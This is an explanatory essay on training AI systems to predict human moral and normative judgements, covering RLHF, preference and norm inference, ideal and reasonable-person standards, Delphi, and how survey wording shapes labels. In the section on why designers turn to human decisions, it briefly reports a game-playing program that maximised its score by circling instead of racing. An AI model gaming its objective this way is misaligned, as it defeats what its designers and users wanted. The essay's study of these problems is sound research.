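# Learning human normative judgements from observed decisions when values are uncertain

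## What is learned, from which decisions, and what it means to be uncertain about values

Learning normative judgements from human decisions is a way to build AI systems that act acceptably without first writing down what counts as acceptable. Developers record what people decide should be done in particular cases, train a model to predict what people would decide in new ones, and use the predictions to steer a system's conduct. Anyone whose decision is recorded is called a judge here, whether a surgeon, a paid survey respondent or a magistrate, and the trained model is called a learned judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare pairs of chatbot answers, a model learns to predict which answer they will favour, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the model scores highly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value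 Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call RLHF arguably the most common approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values.

### Why designers turn to human decisions

Computers already make decisions with moral content. Some decisions come too fast for a person to step in (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*). Others are too small to justify a person's time, although thousands of them together matter. In others, such as kidney exchanges, the moral choice is part of a calculation that no person could do. Patients whose willing donors do not match them trade donors with one another, and an algorithm searches for the trades that yield the most transplants. When two sets of trades yield equally many, the algorithm still leaves someone out, and a programmer either tells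 it whom to favour or leaves the choice to accident.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) starts from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules. People often have sound intuitions about particular cases but cannot state the rule behind them. Rules also depend on concepts that a machine has to recognise. A rule that mentions gender works only as well as the system can identify gender, and the paper cites commercial classifiers that erred on 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. Simple objectives can also fail. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a program that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by going round in circles without finishing the race.

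Even someone who could write rules perfectly would still have to choose a morality, since people hold conflicting moral views and nobody has settled which is right. The system's design may also favour some views over others. Gabriel observes that a system built to maximise a total fits utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest happiness overall, more easily than it fits a theory of rights, which forbids doing certain things to a person whatever the total.

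Gabriel thinks learning from cases solves fewer of these problems than it seems to. People need only recognise good conduct when they see it, but someone still has to choose the people and the data, and decide whether to leave out sociopaths and fanatics. There is also a gap between facts and values, because a record of what people choose is a fact about people, and people can be wrong. He concludes that existing choices alone cannot make an AI system ethical. A designer can accept this and still learn from decisions if there is some reason from outside the data to treat these particular judges as a guide.

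### Norms, judgements and credences

A normative judgement is a verdict on what someone should do or whether someone has broken a rule, such as "You shouldn't have read her letter." A descriptive judgement is a claim about the facts, such as "The envelope was already open." Real decisions involve both. A person who would give a kidney to the younger of two patients may believe that the young have a stronger claim to it, or only that a younger patient will get more years of use from it. The decision alone doesn't show which of these the person believes.

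A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow and disapproves of them breaking. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new employee at a care home, who has to find out where to walk without disturbing the residents, when it is all right to change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. None of this is written down, so the employee learns by watching what others do and noticing what gets reprimanded. Norms need not be good or even useful, and a rule remains the group's norm even if someone judges it to be wrong. Researchers use the term "silly rules" for norms such as many dress codes, which groups enforce as seriously as rules that prevent harm.

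Uncertainty about values, also called moral or normative uncertainty, means not knowing which moral view is right, or how much each consideration counts, even when all the facts are known. For example, a woman deciding whether to give up her job to look after her father may be unsure how long he will need her. This is uncertainty about facts, which a doctor might reduce. She may also be unsure how far his comfort should outweigh her career, which is a question of values that a doctor can't settle for her. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) follows the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-authors in making the same distinction between uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters and uncertainty about descriptive ones.

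A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A walker might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain. The woman might have a credence of 0.6 that children owe their parents care even when this requires serious sacrifice, and 0.4 that they do not. Philosophers have proposed rules for acting on credences in moral views, notably maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option under every moral view, weighting the scores by the credences, and choosing the option with the highest total.

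### One treatment, two patients

Suppose a hospital has one course of a treatment and two patients who need it, X and Y. X is younger, and Y has waited longer. The hospital describes the case to 100 judges, and 70 choose X.

Freedman and colleagues collected records much like this one by asking 289 people online to choose between fictional kidney patients. Each person judged all 28 pairings of eight profiles, which differed in age, drinking and history of cancer. People largely agreed at the extremes. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness won 94.0% of comparisons, while a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6.4%. An otherwise healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56.1%. The team turned the choices into priority scores and used them only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. Even so, in simulations, patients with the top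 profile got a match nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one.

Such choices are also less firm than a tally suggests. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes disagreement and hesitation as pervasive in kidney experiments, even under controlled designs. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed doubt about their own judgements. Some of the hospital's 100 judges would probably do the same. Designers can use such a record in three ways.

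Imitation means training a system to do what a person would do in the same situation. The system is trained on descriptions of situations, each paired with the decision a person made, and learns a policy, which is a mapping from situations to decisions. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes the aim as a policy that matches the expert's. Developers of language models use imitation when they fine-tune a model on answers that people have written. From the hospital's record, an imitating system would learn that X has a 70% chance of being chosen in cases like this one, but not why. This prediction doesn't settle what the system should do. If it drew its decisions at random in proportion to the prediction, it would treat Y in about three such cases out of ten, though perhaps none of the 100 judges thinks a lottery is the right way to decide.

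Preference inference means estimating the values that best explain people's choices, so that a system can act on those values instead of copying the choices. Its inputs are the choices, a description of the options and a choice model, which is an assumption about how values produce choices, including how often people err. Its output is a score for each option or a weight for each feature. Inverse reinforcement learning does this for sequences of actions, and RLHF fits its scoring model to pairwise choices. Under the choice model that Freedman and colleagues used, a 70 to 30 split in favour of X over Y makes X's score seven-thirds of Y's. With enough other cases, a designer could estimate how much a year of youth counts against a year of waiting and apply the weights to patients unlike X or Y. The scores are easy to over-interpret. In the kidney study, the top profile scored more than four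 times as high as the runner-up. The team took this as a sign of how rarely anyone preferred the runner-up, and warned against concluding that saving the first patient is four times as important. Preference inference is also less distinct from imitation than these definitions suggest. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a mathematical equivalence between fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations and a method that learns rewards, and uses it to recover rewards from the fine-tuned model.

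Norm inference means working out the rules that a group shares from what its members do and how they respond to one another. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) treats a norm as a function that classifies any course of behaviour as compliance or violation. Its method uses observed conduct to assign probabilities to candidate obligations and prohibitions. Conduct that runs against self-interest is especially informative, as when someone walks past ripe apples in another's territory. The hospital's record provides little evidence of this kind. The 70 choices of X fit the rule "treat the younger patient first", but they also fit private opinions that happen to agree. If a rule counts as a norm only when people comply at least 90% of the time, the 30 choices of Y are strong evidence against any norm that requires X. The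 record does not show whether colleagues reprimand a doctor who treats Y, which would be more useful evidence. If nobody objects, the group permits both choices, even if most doctors choose X.

Current language models are bad at telling rules from habits that nobody enforces. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer among agents that had some unenforced habits and shared their reasoning only with those who followed an unstated rule. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer's description of the rule also included a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Copying of the habits persisted even when the experimenters penalised it. In tests by Li and colleagues, the best language model both finished its task and followed the hidden rule in 55.3% of episodes.

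### Preferences or the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, dispute the assumption behind preference inference that preferences are the right thing to infer. They criticise a group of views they call preferentism: that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences; that rational agents maximise expected utility; and that an aligned AI system satisfies the preferences of one person, or the combined preferences of many.

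The argument starts from the premise that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences change with context, experience and the opinions of those around them. An instruction to satisfy a person's preferences is therefore incomplete, because it could mean the preferences they have today, will have next year or would have after reflection. A system that optimises for today's preferences may end up manipulating them.

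Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then argue that people who compare chatbot answers are usually judging which response is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting which they would like for themselves. A judge at a baking contest who dislikes coconut can likewise mark a coconut cake fairly. On this reading, the raters' choices are data about a standard, and RLHF already aligns systems with standards, although its developers describe it in terms of preferences.

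Combining the preferences of many people adds a further difficulty. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding them up. Under the theorem, if the people and the AI system all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers whatever all the people prefer, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the premises, because even one person's values may not fit on a single scale. They also doubt that counting people's answers reveals what matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, which is good evidence that they would enjoy it. But it doesn't settle whether the model should generate them, because the copyright holders might deserve a veto.

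Their alternative is to align each system with the normative standards of its social role, and those standards should be negotiated by the people with a stake in them. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road; an assistant should respect its user's autonomy and refuse to harm others. For the hospital, the question to the judges would change from "whom would you rather save?" to "what may a person who allocates treatment take into account?" Freedman and colleagues asked something close to the second question before they asked the first. Of 100 respondents, 80 said age was something a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and 10 said it ought not, although the survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the first figure. Most did not find race acceptable. A respondent could privately favour patients of their own race and still hold that an allocator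 must ignore race, a view that only the question about the role would reveal.

People may not agree on standards either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms is far easier than agreeing on one scale for ranking all outcomes, and that where people disagree, a system could follow the norms they would hypothetically accept. But somebody has to predict what people would accept, and the natural evidence is how they decide cases, so the problem of learning from decisions remains. The law's reasonable person, an imagined judge whose conduct sets the standard, raises the same difficulty. Gabriel's objection also applies to norms. Many are oppressive, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say, and a norm that a group enforces is as much a fact about the group as its preferences are. Their argument is strongest on evidence, because a designer does have to say which standard the judges are applying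 before counting their votes.

The value of the hospital's record depends first on whether predicted decisions can represent uncertainty about values. A 70% share of decisions for X does not establish a credence of 0.7 that X should have the treatment, because 70 people certain of X and 30 certain of Y would leave the same record as 100 people who waver between them. Takeshita and colleagues made this kind of inference when they gave three moral theories equal credence because a survey had found philosophers split about evenly among them. A second question is how an observer can infer a group's shared rule from conduct and punishment when the same conduct fits many rules. A third is how imitation changes outcomes. If 100 doctors each decided one such case for themselves, about 30 patients like Y would get the treatment, whereas none would if a single system copied the majority in all 100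 cases.

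## Whose judgement should be predicted

The hospital's 100 judges favoured X by 70 to 30, but a different hundred might have favoured Y. The choice of judges mattered in a study by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, who asked people whether the defendants in accident cases he had written were negligent. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small class of law and economics students decided almost unanimously by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The same comparison made no reliable difference to the verdicts of 99 ordinary US residents. A model trained on the students' verdicts would predict the residents' verdicts badly, and a designer could not tell from the verdicts alone which set to use.

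A designer can try to predict the judgements of one of three main candidates, which are the average person, an ideal judge who knows more and has fewer biases than real people, and the law's reasonable person.

### The average person

A designer can predict the average person with a survey and some arithmetic, and doesn't have to decide whose morals are best. But "average" can mean either what most people do or what most people think should be done. For example, most drivers may exceed the speed limit on an empty road and still think a self-driving taxi shouldn't.

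Courts long ago rejected common practice as the final test. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable. As Tobia and colleagues recount, it accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but added that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

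Majority opinion can be wrong too. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe. They contrast moral questions with a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean of their guesses was very close to its true weight. Anyone can check the ox's weight on a scale, but nobody can check a moral average this way, and Talat and colleagues call treating the two alike a category error.

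### The ideal judge

One response is to count only the judgements that good judges make under good conditions. The philosopher John Rawls proposed this in his 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics". His competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, and understands with some sympathy the interests in conflict. The judge must also be reasonable, which for Rawls means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and knowing and allowing for one's own prejudices.

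Even a competent judge can judge badly, so Rawls counts only considered judgements. The judge must not stand to gain from the verdict or suffer for it. The conflict of interests must be real rather than hypothetical, and the judge must have looked into the facts and given each side a fair chance to speak. The judge must feel certain of the verdict, and other competent judges must have reached the same verdict in similar cases. Finally, the judge must have reached the verdict intuitively, without consciously applying a moral principle.

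This last condition matters because Rawls wanted to use the judgements to discover principles. He looked for principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the verdicts that competent judges had reached without them. If the judges had already been applying a principle, finding it in their verdicts would not support it. The principles gain further support if competent judges accept them after open discussion, and if a judge is willing to give up a verdict that conflicts with one of them.

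Very little of the data that AI developers collect would meet Rawls's criteria. He would discard all 100 of the hospital's answers because the cases are hypothetical. Even if the cases had been real, he would discard the answers of judges who doubted their own verdicts, as some people did in Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation.

Ideal-observer theories go further and don't require the judge to exist. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith described an impartial spectator whose approval we try to imagine. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth defined a right act, roughly, as one that an ideal observer would approve of. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how things are for everyone affected, has no personal stake or particular attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. A designer could in principle survey Rawls's judges,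 but Firth's observer doesn't exist, so the designer would have to extrapolate its verdicts from those of people who lack its qualities.

The main objection is that nobody can describe the ideal judge without making moral assumptions. If the judge must be impartial, we have to say between whom, because an observer who counts a pig's pain as much as a person's is as impartial as one who counts only people's. Requiring the judge to have no particular attachments is also a moral assumption, because it excludes the view that a father should care more about his own daughter than about a stranger. A designer can leave such matters open, but then two fully informed and impartial observers may disagree about whether X or Y should have the treatment. If the designer adds traits until the observers agree, the choice of traits determines who gets the treatment.

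I don't think this defeats the idea entirely, because some of the traits are nearly uncontroversial. Almost every moral view implies that people judge better when they know the facts and nobody has bribed them. A designer can use these traits to filter a data set, for example by removing answers from people who misunderstood the case. The filter won't settle disputes between careful people. A designer who wants a single answer to those disputes will have to make extra assumptions and defend them on moral grounds.

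AI developers also use imagined judges. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. This ideal judge is tied to a role, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. But no one has surveyed such professionals about each case, so the model has to infer both what the professional is like and what they would decide.

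### The reasonable person

Courts needed a model person who was better than average but whom ordinary people could live up to, so in negligence cases they ask whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. This test is a standard, which takes judgement to apply, rather than a rule like a speed limit. For example, a grocery store has to clean up spills within a reasonable time, but no statute specifies the number of minutes.

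Legal scholars disagree about who the reasonable person is. Some say that reasonable care is average care. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, quotes a mocking reply from Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court, who pointed out that the statistically average person was a married, working, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree. Others say that reasonable care is the care people ought to take. Economists of law give this a formula. If a precaution costs *B*, and leaving it out creates a probability *P* of a loss *L*, then a person who leaves it out is negligent when

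*B* < *P* × *L*.

A $100 handrail that prevents a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury is worth fitting, because the expected loss without it is $500.

Tobia tested what ordinary people mean by "reasonable". In his first experiment, 48 people recruited online gave the reasonable amount of 20 things, such as the calories a person eats in a day or the books read in a year. He took the items from an earlier study by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, in which other people had estimated the average and ideal amounts. For 17 of the 20 items, the mean reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal, where chance would put about a third of them. If "reasonable" meant just one of the two, the answers should have scattered on both sides of it. The average and the ideal together predicted the reasonable amount better than either did alone, and they had similar weights.

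He then gave the same items to 59 people and asked them to imagine they were on a jury. A third experiment used 13 quantities from real legal disputes. The pattern held in both experiments. The figures below are group means from this work, including some that Tobia and colleagues report.

| Quantity | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34 | 46 | 68 |
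| Weeks of delay before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Weeks in which a buyer can return a product | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28 | 32 | 35 |
| Unexpected costs on a $10,000 building job | $2,500 | $1,700 | $1,300 |

Tobia concludes that reasonableness is partly statistical and partly prescriptive. The data support this for groups but are weaker evidence about individuals, because different people estimated the average, ideal and reasonable amounts, and the analysis compares group means. If half the jurors thought a reasonable delay was the average one and the other half thought it was the ideal one, the mean would also fall between the two, even though no juror had combined them. The "average" here is also what people believe is average, which may differ from what is actually common.

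Suppose the courts become slower and everyone notices, so the believed average delay rises while the ideal stays at seven weeks. Under the hybrid, the delay that people call reasonable should rise too. A learned judge that predicts what people find reasonable will then accept more delay than before, even though nobody has changed their mind about how long a trial ought to take.

Tobia and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,351 people in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Lithuania and the United States. They randomly assigned each person to estimate average, ideal or legally reasonable amounts, and they report "a subtle commonality" across languages and legal systems. Under the hybrid view, populations with different habits and ideals should still name different reasonable amounts, each between that population's average and its ideal. Experts seem to share the hybrid view. In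 a survey of more than 600 American law professors, 84% favoured considering what is ordinary or customary when assessing reasonableness, 70% favoured considering what is good or fair, and more than half favoured both. Only 40% favoured considering what is efficient.

Jaeger's experiment gives the clearest evidence against the economic formula. He told people that either 10% or 90% of others in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution, and separately varied whether its benefits exceeded its cost. On a 21-point scale, people rated the defendant's negligence about 5 points higher when the precaution was common, but only 1.1 points higher when it was worth its cost, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. However, the instructions mentioned "ordinary care", which may have favoured custom. Tobia (2026) reviews this and other research in *Reconstructing Reasonableness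 with Social Science* and finds that it counts against both cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral ideal as accounts of what ordinary people mean by "reasonable".

The reasonable person has two advantages as a judge to predict. Ordinary people can estimate how a reasonable person would act more readily than they can estimate how Firth's observer would, and the reasonable person, unlike the average person, gives some weight to what people think is right. But this standard is still subject to people's errors. Tobia and colleagues note, for instance, that people's verdicts on reasonableness depend partly on how things happened to turn out.

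### Asking language models what is reasonable

Surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models can predict what people will call reasonable. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments with models in place of people and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. He used models from several companies, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and usually told them to answer as a particular person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leaned Democrat. Models are trained on a great deal of legal text, and they also tend to give the answer a question seems to invite. To limit both problems, Arbel presented each version of a case in a fresh session, so that the model could not see the others, and compared the answers across versions.

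The first experiment repeated Jaeger's. Law textbooks treat custom only as evidence of proper care, so a model reciting doctrine should have given more weight to cost. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more weight to custom. Averaged over seven models, making the precaution common raised the negligence score by 9.7 points, and making it worth its cost raised the score by 4.4. But the effect of custom was nearly twice as large as in people, and the effect of cost was about four times as large. Arbel suggests that the models may have picked up some economics from legal texts, or that people do care a little about cost and Jaeger's sample was too small to show it.

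The second experiment, by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, concerned consent. A customer buys something mainly for the reward points and plans to give the item away. In one version the clerk lies about what the item is, and in the other about the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer had consented more fully in that version, which is the reverse of what one would expect from legal doctrine. Seven of the eight models that Arbel tested rated consent in the same way. In the third experiment, on contracts, the models' answers resembled those of ordinary consumers, who think hidden fees are more enforceable than they are fair.

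Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if its answers move in the same direction as theirs when the case changes. This is a reasonable test of whether a model has picked up which considerations matter to people, but it isn't enough for a model that has to decide cases. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the customer's consent at 3.7 when the clerk lied about the item and 4.7 when the clerk lied about the points. The models passed the test, with ratings of 2.1 and 2.4. But a system that treated any rating above the midpoint of 4 as consent would find consent in the second case if it used people's ratings, and in neither case if it used the models' ratings.

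Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared models' answers directly with people's. They asked 500 people 25 questions, 13 of them from Tobia's work. About half the people gave reasonable amounts and the rest gave ideal ones. They also asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amounts, 20 times each and without written reasoning. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but the distributions were detectably different on 23 of the 25 questions. On 19 questions, the models tended to give higher or lower figures than people did. Most of these shifts were moderate, but not all, as the medians for these questions show.

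| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Length of a ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues describe the models' answers as more favourable to the government and, more tentatively, to corporations. Part of this may be due to some models recalling US immigration law, which sets a 90-day period for removing someone who has been ordered to leave. That would still be a failure to predict people, and it fits the researchers' observation that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. For example, when asked how much notice a landlord should give, most models answered 24 hours almost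 every time.

The models' answers also varied less than people's on most questions. At least half of the models' answers about what a city should charge for a demonstration permit were exactly $50, whereas half of the human answers were $75 or more away from the human median. On immigrant detention, however, the models' answers varied more than people's. A designer who used models in place of a jury would usually see more agreement than a real jury would have. The models would also represent some jurors better than others, because their answers were closer to those of men, white people, graduates and people over 45 than to those of everyone else. These differences were small, but they appeared in every company's models.

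### Delphi, a judge trained on a crowd

Arbel and Patel and colleagues tested general-purpose models, whereas researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built a model, Delphi, specifically to give moral judgements. They first released it in 2021, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, gives the fullest account. They combined existing data sets into a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, made mostly by educated, white Americans doing paid online work. They then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to predict these judgements. A user types in a situation and Delphi returns a short verdict. For example, it calls killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong".

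Delphi scored 92.8% on situations it had not seen in training, against 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. Three online workers rated whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority view counted. The score therefore measures how often most such workers would accept Delphi's answer, and it would be just as high if they all shared a prejudice.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice with about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6% of those about groups such as the poor, the homeless and the rich. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%, so part of the problem was that Delphi had judged whether people have these rights in practice. Delphi also classed eating with the left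 hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive, and it did poorly on unusual questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 procedure because it looks for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases, but the resemblance is limited. Rawls chose competent judges and kept only judgements that they felt sure of and had made about real conflicts after inquiry, whereas Delphi was trained on quick reactions to a line or two of text. He also wanted principles that a person could read and dispute, and what Delphi learned is stored only as the parameters of a network. The researchers acknowledge that a crowd's judgements carry the crowd's biases, and they cite Rawls's later view that principles of justice should correct common opinion as well as be drawn from it. They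 tried this in a small way by adding ten moral rules, including "do not kill", and having a program find the verdict that best fitted both the rules and Delphi's predictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on morally charged trick questions and fell by 2 points on ordinary ones.

Talat and colleagues criticise the 2021 version of Delphi on more basic grounds. Its developers had called it a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right. Talat and colleagues reply that making a moral judgement means claiming how things ought to be, so a system that produces such judgements is prescribing, whatever its developers intended. They add that disagreement is useful when describing people's beliefs but becomes a contradiction in a moral code, and that Delphi removes it by giving one answer. Nobody can argue with an average, but societies changed their minds about slavery and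 homosexuality because dissenters argued with the majority.

Jiang and colleagues partly answer this question in their later paper. They write that they designed Delphi to predict judgements, not to prescribe a "moral truth", that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in its training data, and that it isn't ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They also argue that researchers have less room to impose their own views when a system learns from many people than when researchers write its rules.

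This justifies the research, but not the form of Delphi's answers. When asked about drinking coffee if you're Mormon, the 2021 version answered "you shouldn't". That tells the reader to obey a norm, whereas "the Mormon church has traditionally forbidden coffee" would have reported it. Developers could fix this by having a learned judge state whose view it is predicting and how many of those people would disagree.

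Better wording doesn't help once a system acts on the prediction. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and other researchers used it to keep software agents from doing harm in text-based games. The predicted judgement determines what happens in these cases, so Talat and colleagues are right that it functions as a verdict. They worry that nobody answers for it, because the workers who supplied the judgements never saw the new case and the developers say that they only predicted what people would think. If the hospital refused Y the treatment because of a prediction, Y could reasonably ask for the reasons, and learning that 70% of people would have chosen X would give Y nothing to dispute. Someone at the hospital would have to adopt the decision as their own and defend it.

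## How the question put to people changes the judgement recorded

After choosing its 100 judges, the hospital has to decide what to ask them. It could ask who should get the treatment, or whom they themselves would treat. It could ask only about facts, such as how ill each patient is, and work out a decision from the answers. It could also tell the judges that their answers will train a machine, ask them again a week later, or let them refuse to choose. Experiments suggest that all of these choices affect the answers the hospital gets.

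### Labelling facts and judging violations

Many rules forbid things that have certain features. If an online forum forbids obscene language, its owner could ask people whether each comment breaks the rule, or ask only whether each comment contains obscene language and have a computer count every yes as a violation. Developers might prefer the second method because questions about facts seem to leave less room for bias, and because somebody may already have collected suitable labels for another purpose.

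In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two methods give the same verdicts. They invented four codes, each with three forbidden features, any one of which was enough for a violation.

| Code | Forbidden features | Extra violations when people labelled facts |
|---|---|---|
| Dress in an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
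| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each one in each condition. In the descriptive condition of the pet code, people looked at a photograph of a dog and said whether it had each of the three features, without knowing about the code. If a person reported at least one feature, the researchers recorded that person's judgement as a violation by the dog. In the normative condition, other people read the code, said whether the dog violated it, and marked the features that justified their answer.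 In total, 3,373 people in the United States and Canada took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

Since the codes depend only on the features, the two conditions should have produced the same verdicts. Instead, the descriptive condition produced more violations under all four codes. The verdicts on individual objects differed by more than chance would easily explain for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Among meals where at least 20% of the descriptive labellers dissented, the figure was 63%. These percentages come from a deliberately difficult collection, because the researchers had picked objects in which someone could arguably see a forbidden feature.

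Vague words don't explain the gap, because disagreement about how big a dog must be to count as large should affect both conditions equally. Missing context is a more plausible explanation, since a skirt that looks ordinary at a party may look short in an office. Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition that again asked only about features but described the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The verdicts still differed from the normative ones on as many as half of the disputed objects. For comments, adding context raised the share with a significant difference from about 4% to about 10%. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

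The form of the codes may account for part of the gap. Someone who wrongly reports each absent feature 10% of the time will report at least one of three absent features 27% of the time, and the computer will count any such error as a violation. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the descriptive group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the normative group did. However, people in the normative group who had just found no violation may have been reluctant to mark a feature that implies one, which slightly weakens this evidence.

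Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Wrongly calling a dog a violation could harm its owner, while wrongly calling it large is only a factual mistake, so people may want to be surer before they find a violation. The researchers did not test this interpretation. One way to test it would be to tell some labellers that a violation leads to a polite reminder and others that it leads to eviction, then check whether the second group finds fewer violations. If the explanation is right, direct judgements of violations contain information that factual labels lack about how people weigh wrongly finding a violation against missing one. A designer could try to estimate that weighting.

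The gap also appeared in trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on either factual labels or direct verdicts, then tested them on direct verdicts about new objects. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and predicted violations where people had found none. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. Results on the forum comments were noisy, but replacing a small language model with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small model on direct verdicts improved it by 5.5%.

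This comparison assumes that the direct verdict is the right answer, which suits a designer who wants to reproduce human verdicts. But people might be lenient for bad reasons, such as sympathy for owners who resemble them. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it, and they note that juries and tax officials often announce a decision without separate findings of fact. Either way, they advise developers to disclose what they asked their labellers, and they advise anyone using a model to judge violations to test it against people's direct judgements of violations.

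### What is right, what people do and what you would do

Suppose a man sees his best friend breaking into a house. He may say yes when asked whether it is right to report the friend, say no when asked whether people report their best friends, and be unsure when asked what he would do. The first question calls for a normative judgement, and the second for a descriptive one about other people's behaviour. The third is harder to classify because his answer could be an honest prediction, a statement of what he thinks he ought to do, or an attempt to look good.

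*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) put these three questions to six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt described someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime had one of four levels of seriousness, and the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The prompt ended with "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" With several wordings of each combination, there were 1,296 prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times.

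When asked whether reporting a crime is right, every model had a median reporting rate above 0.9, and the culprit's relationship to the witness made little difference. When asked what people do, the models predicted much less reporting, especially of minor crimes and of friends and relatives. Their answers about what they themselves would do were closer to their answers about what is right. For a burglary by the witness's best friend, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him is right because personal ties shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but that loyalty keeps people from reporting in such cases.

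The wording of the question therefore determines what kind of data a developer gets from a model used in place of survey respondents. If the developer asks the model what it would do, hoping to learn what a typical person would do, the answer is close to the one it gives when asked what is right. Delphi's verdicts on human rights similarly depended on the wording.

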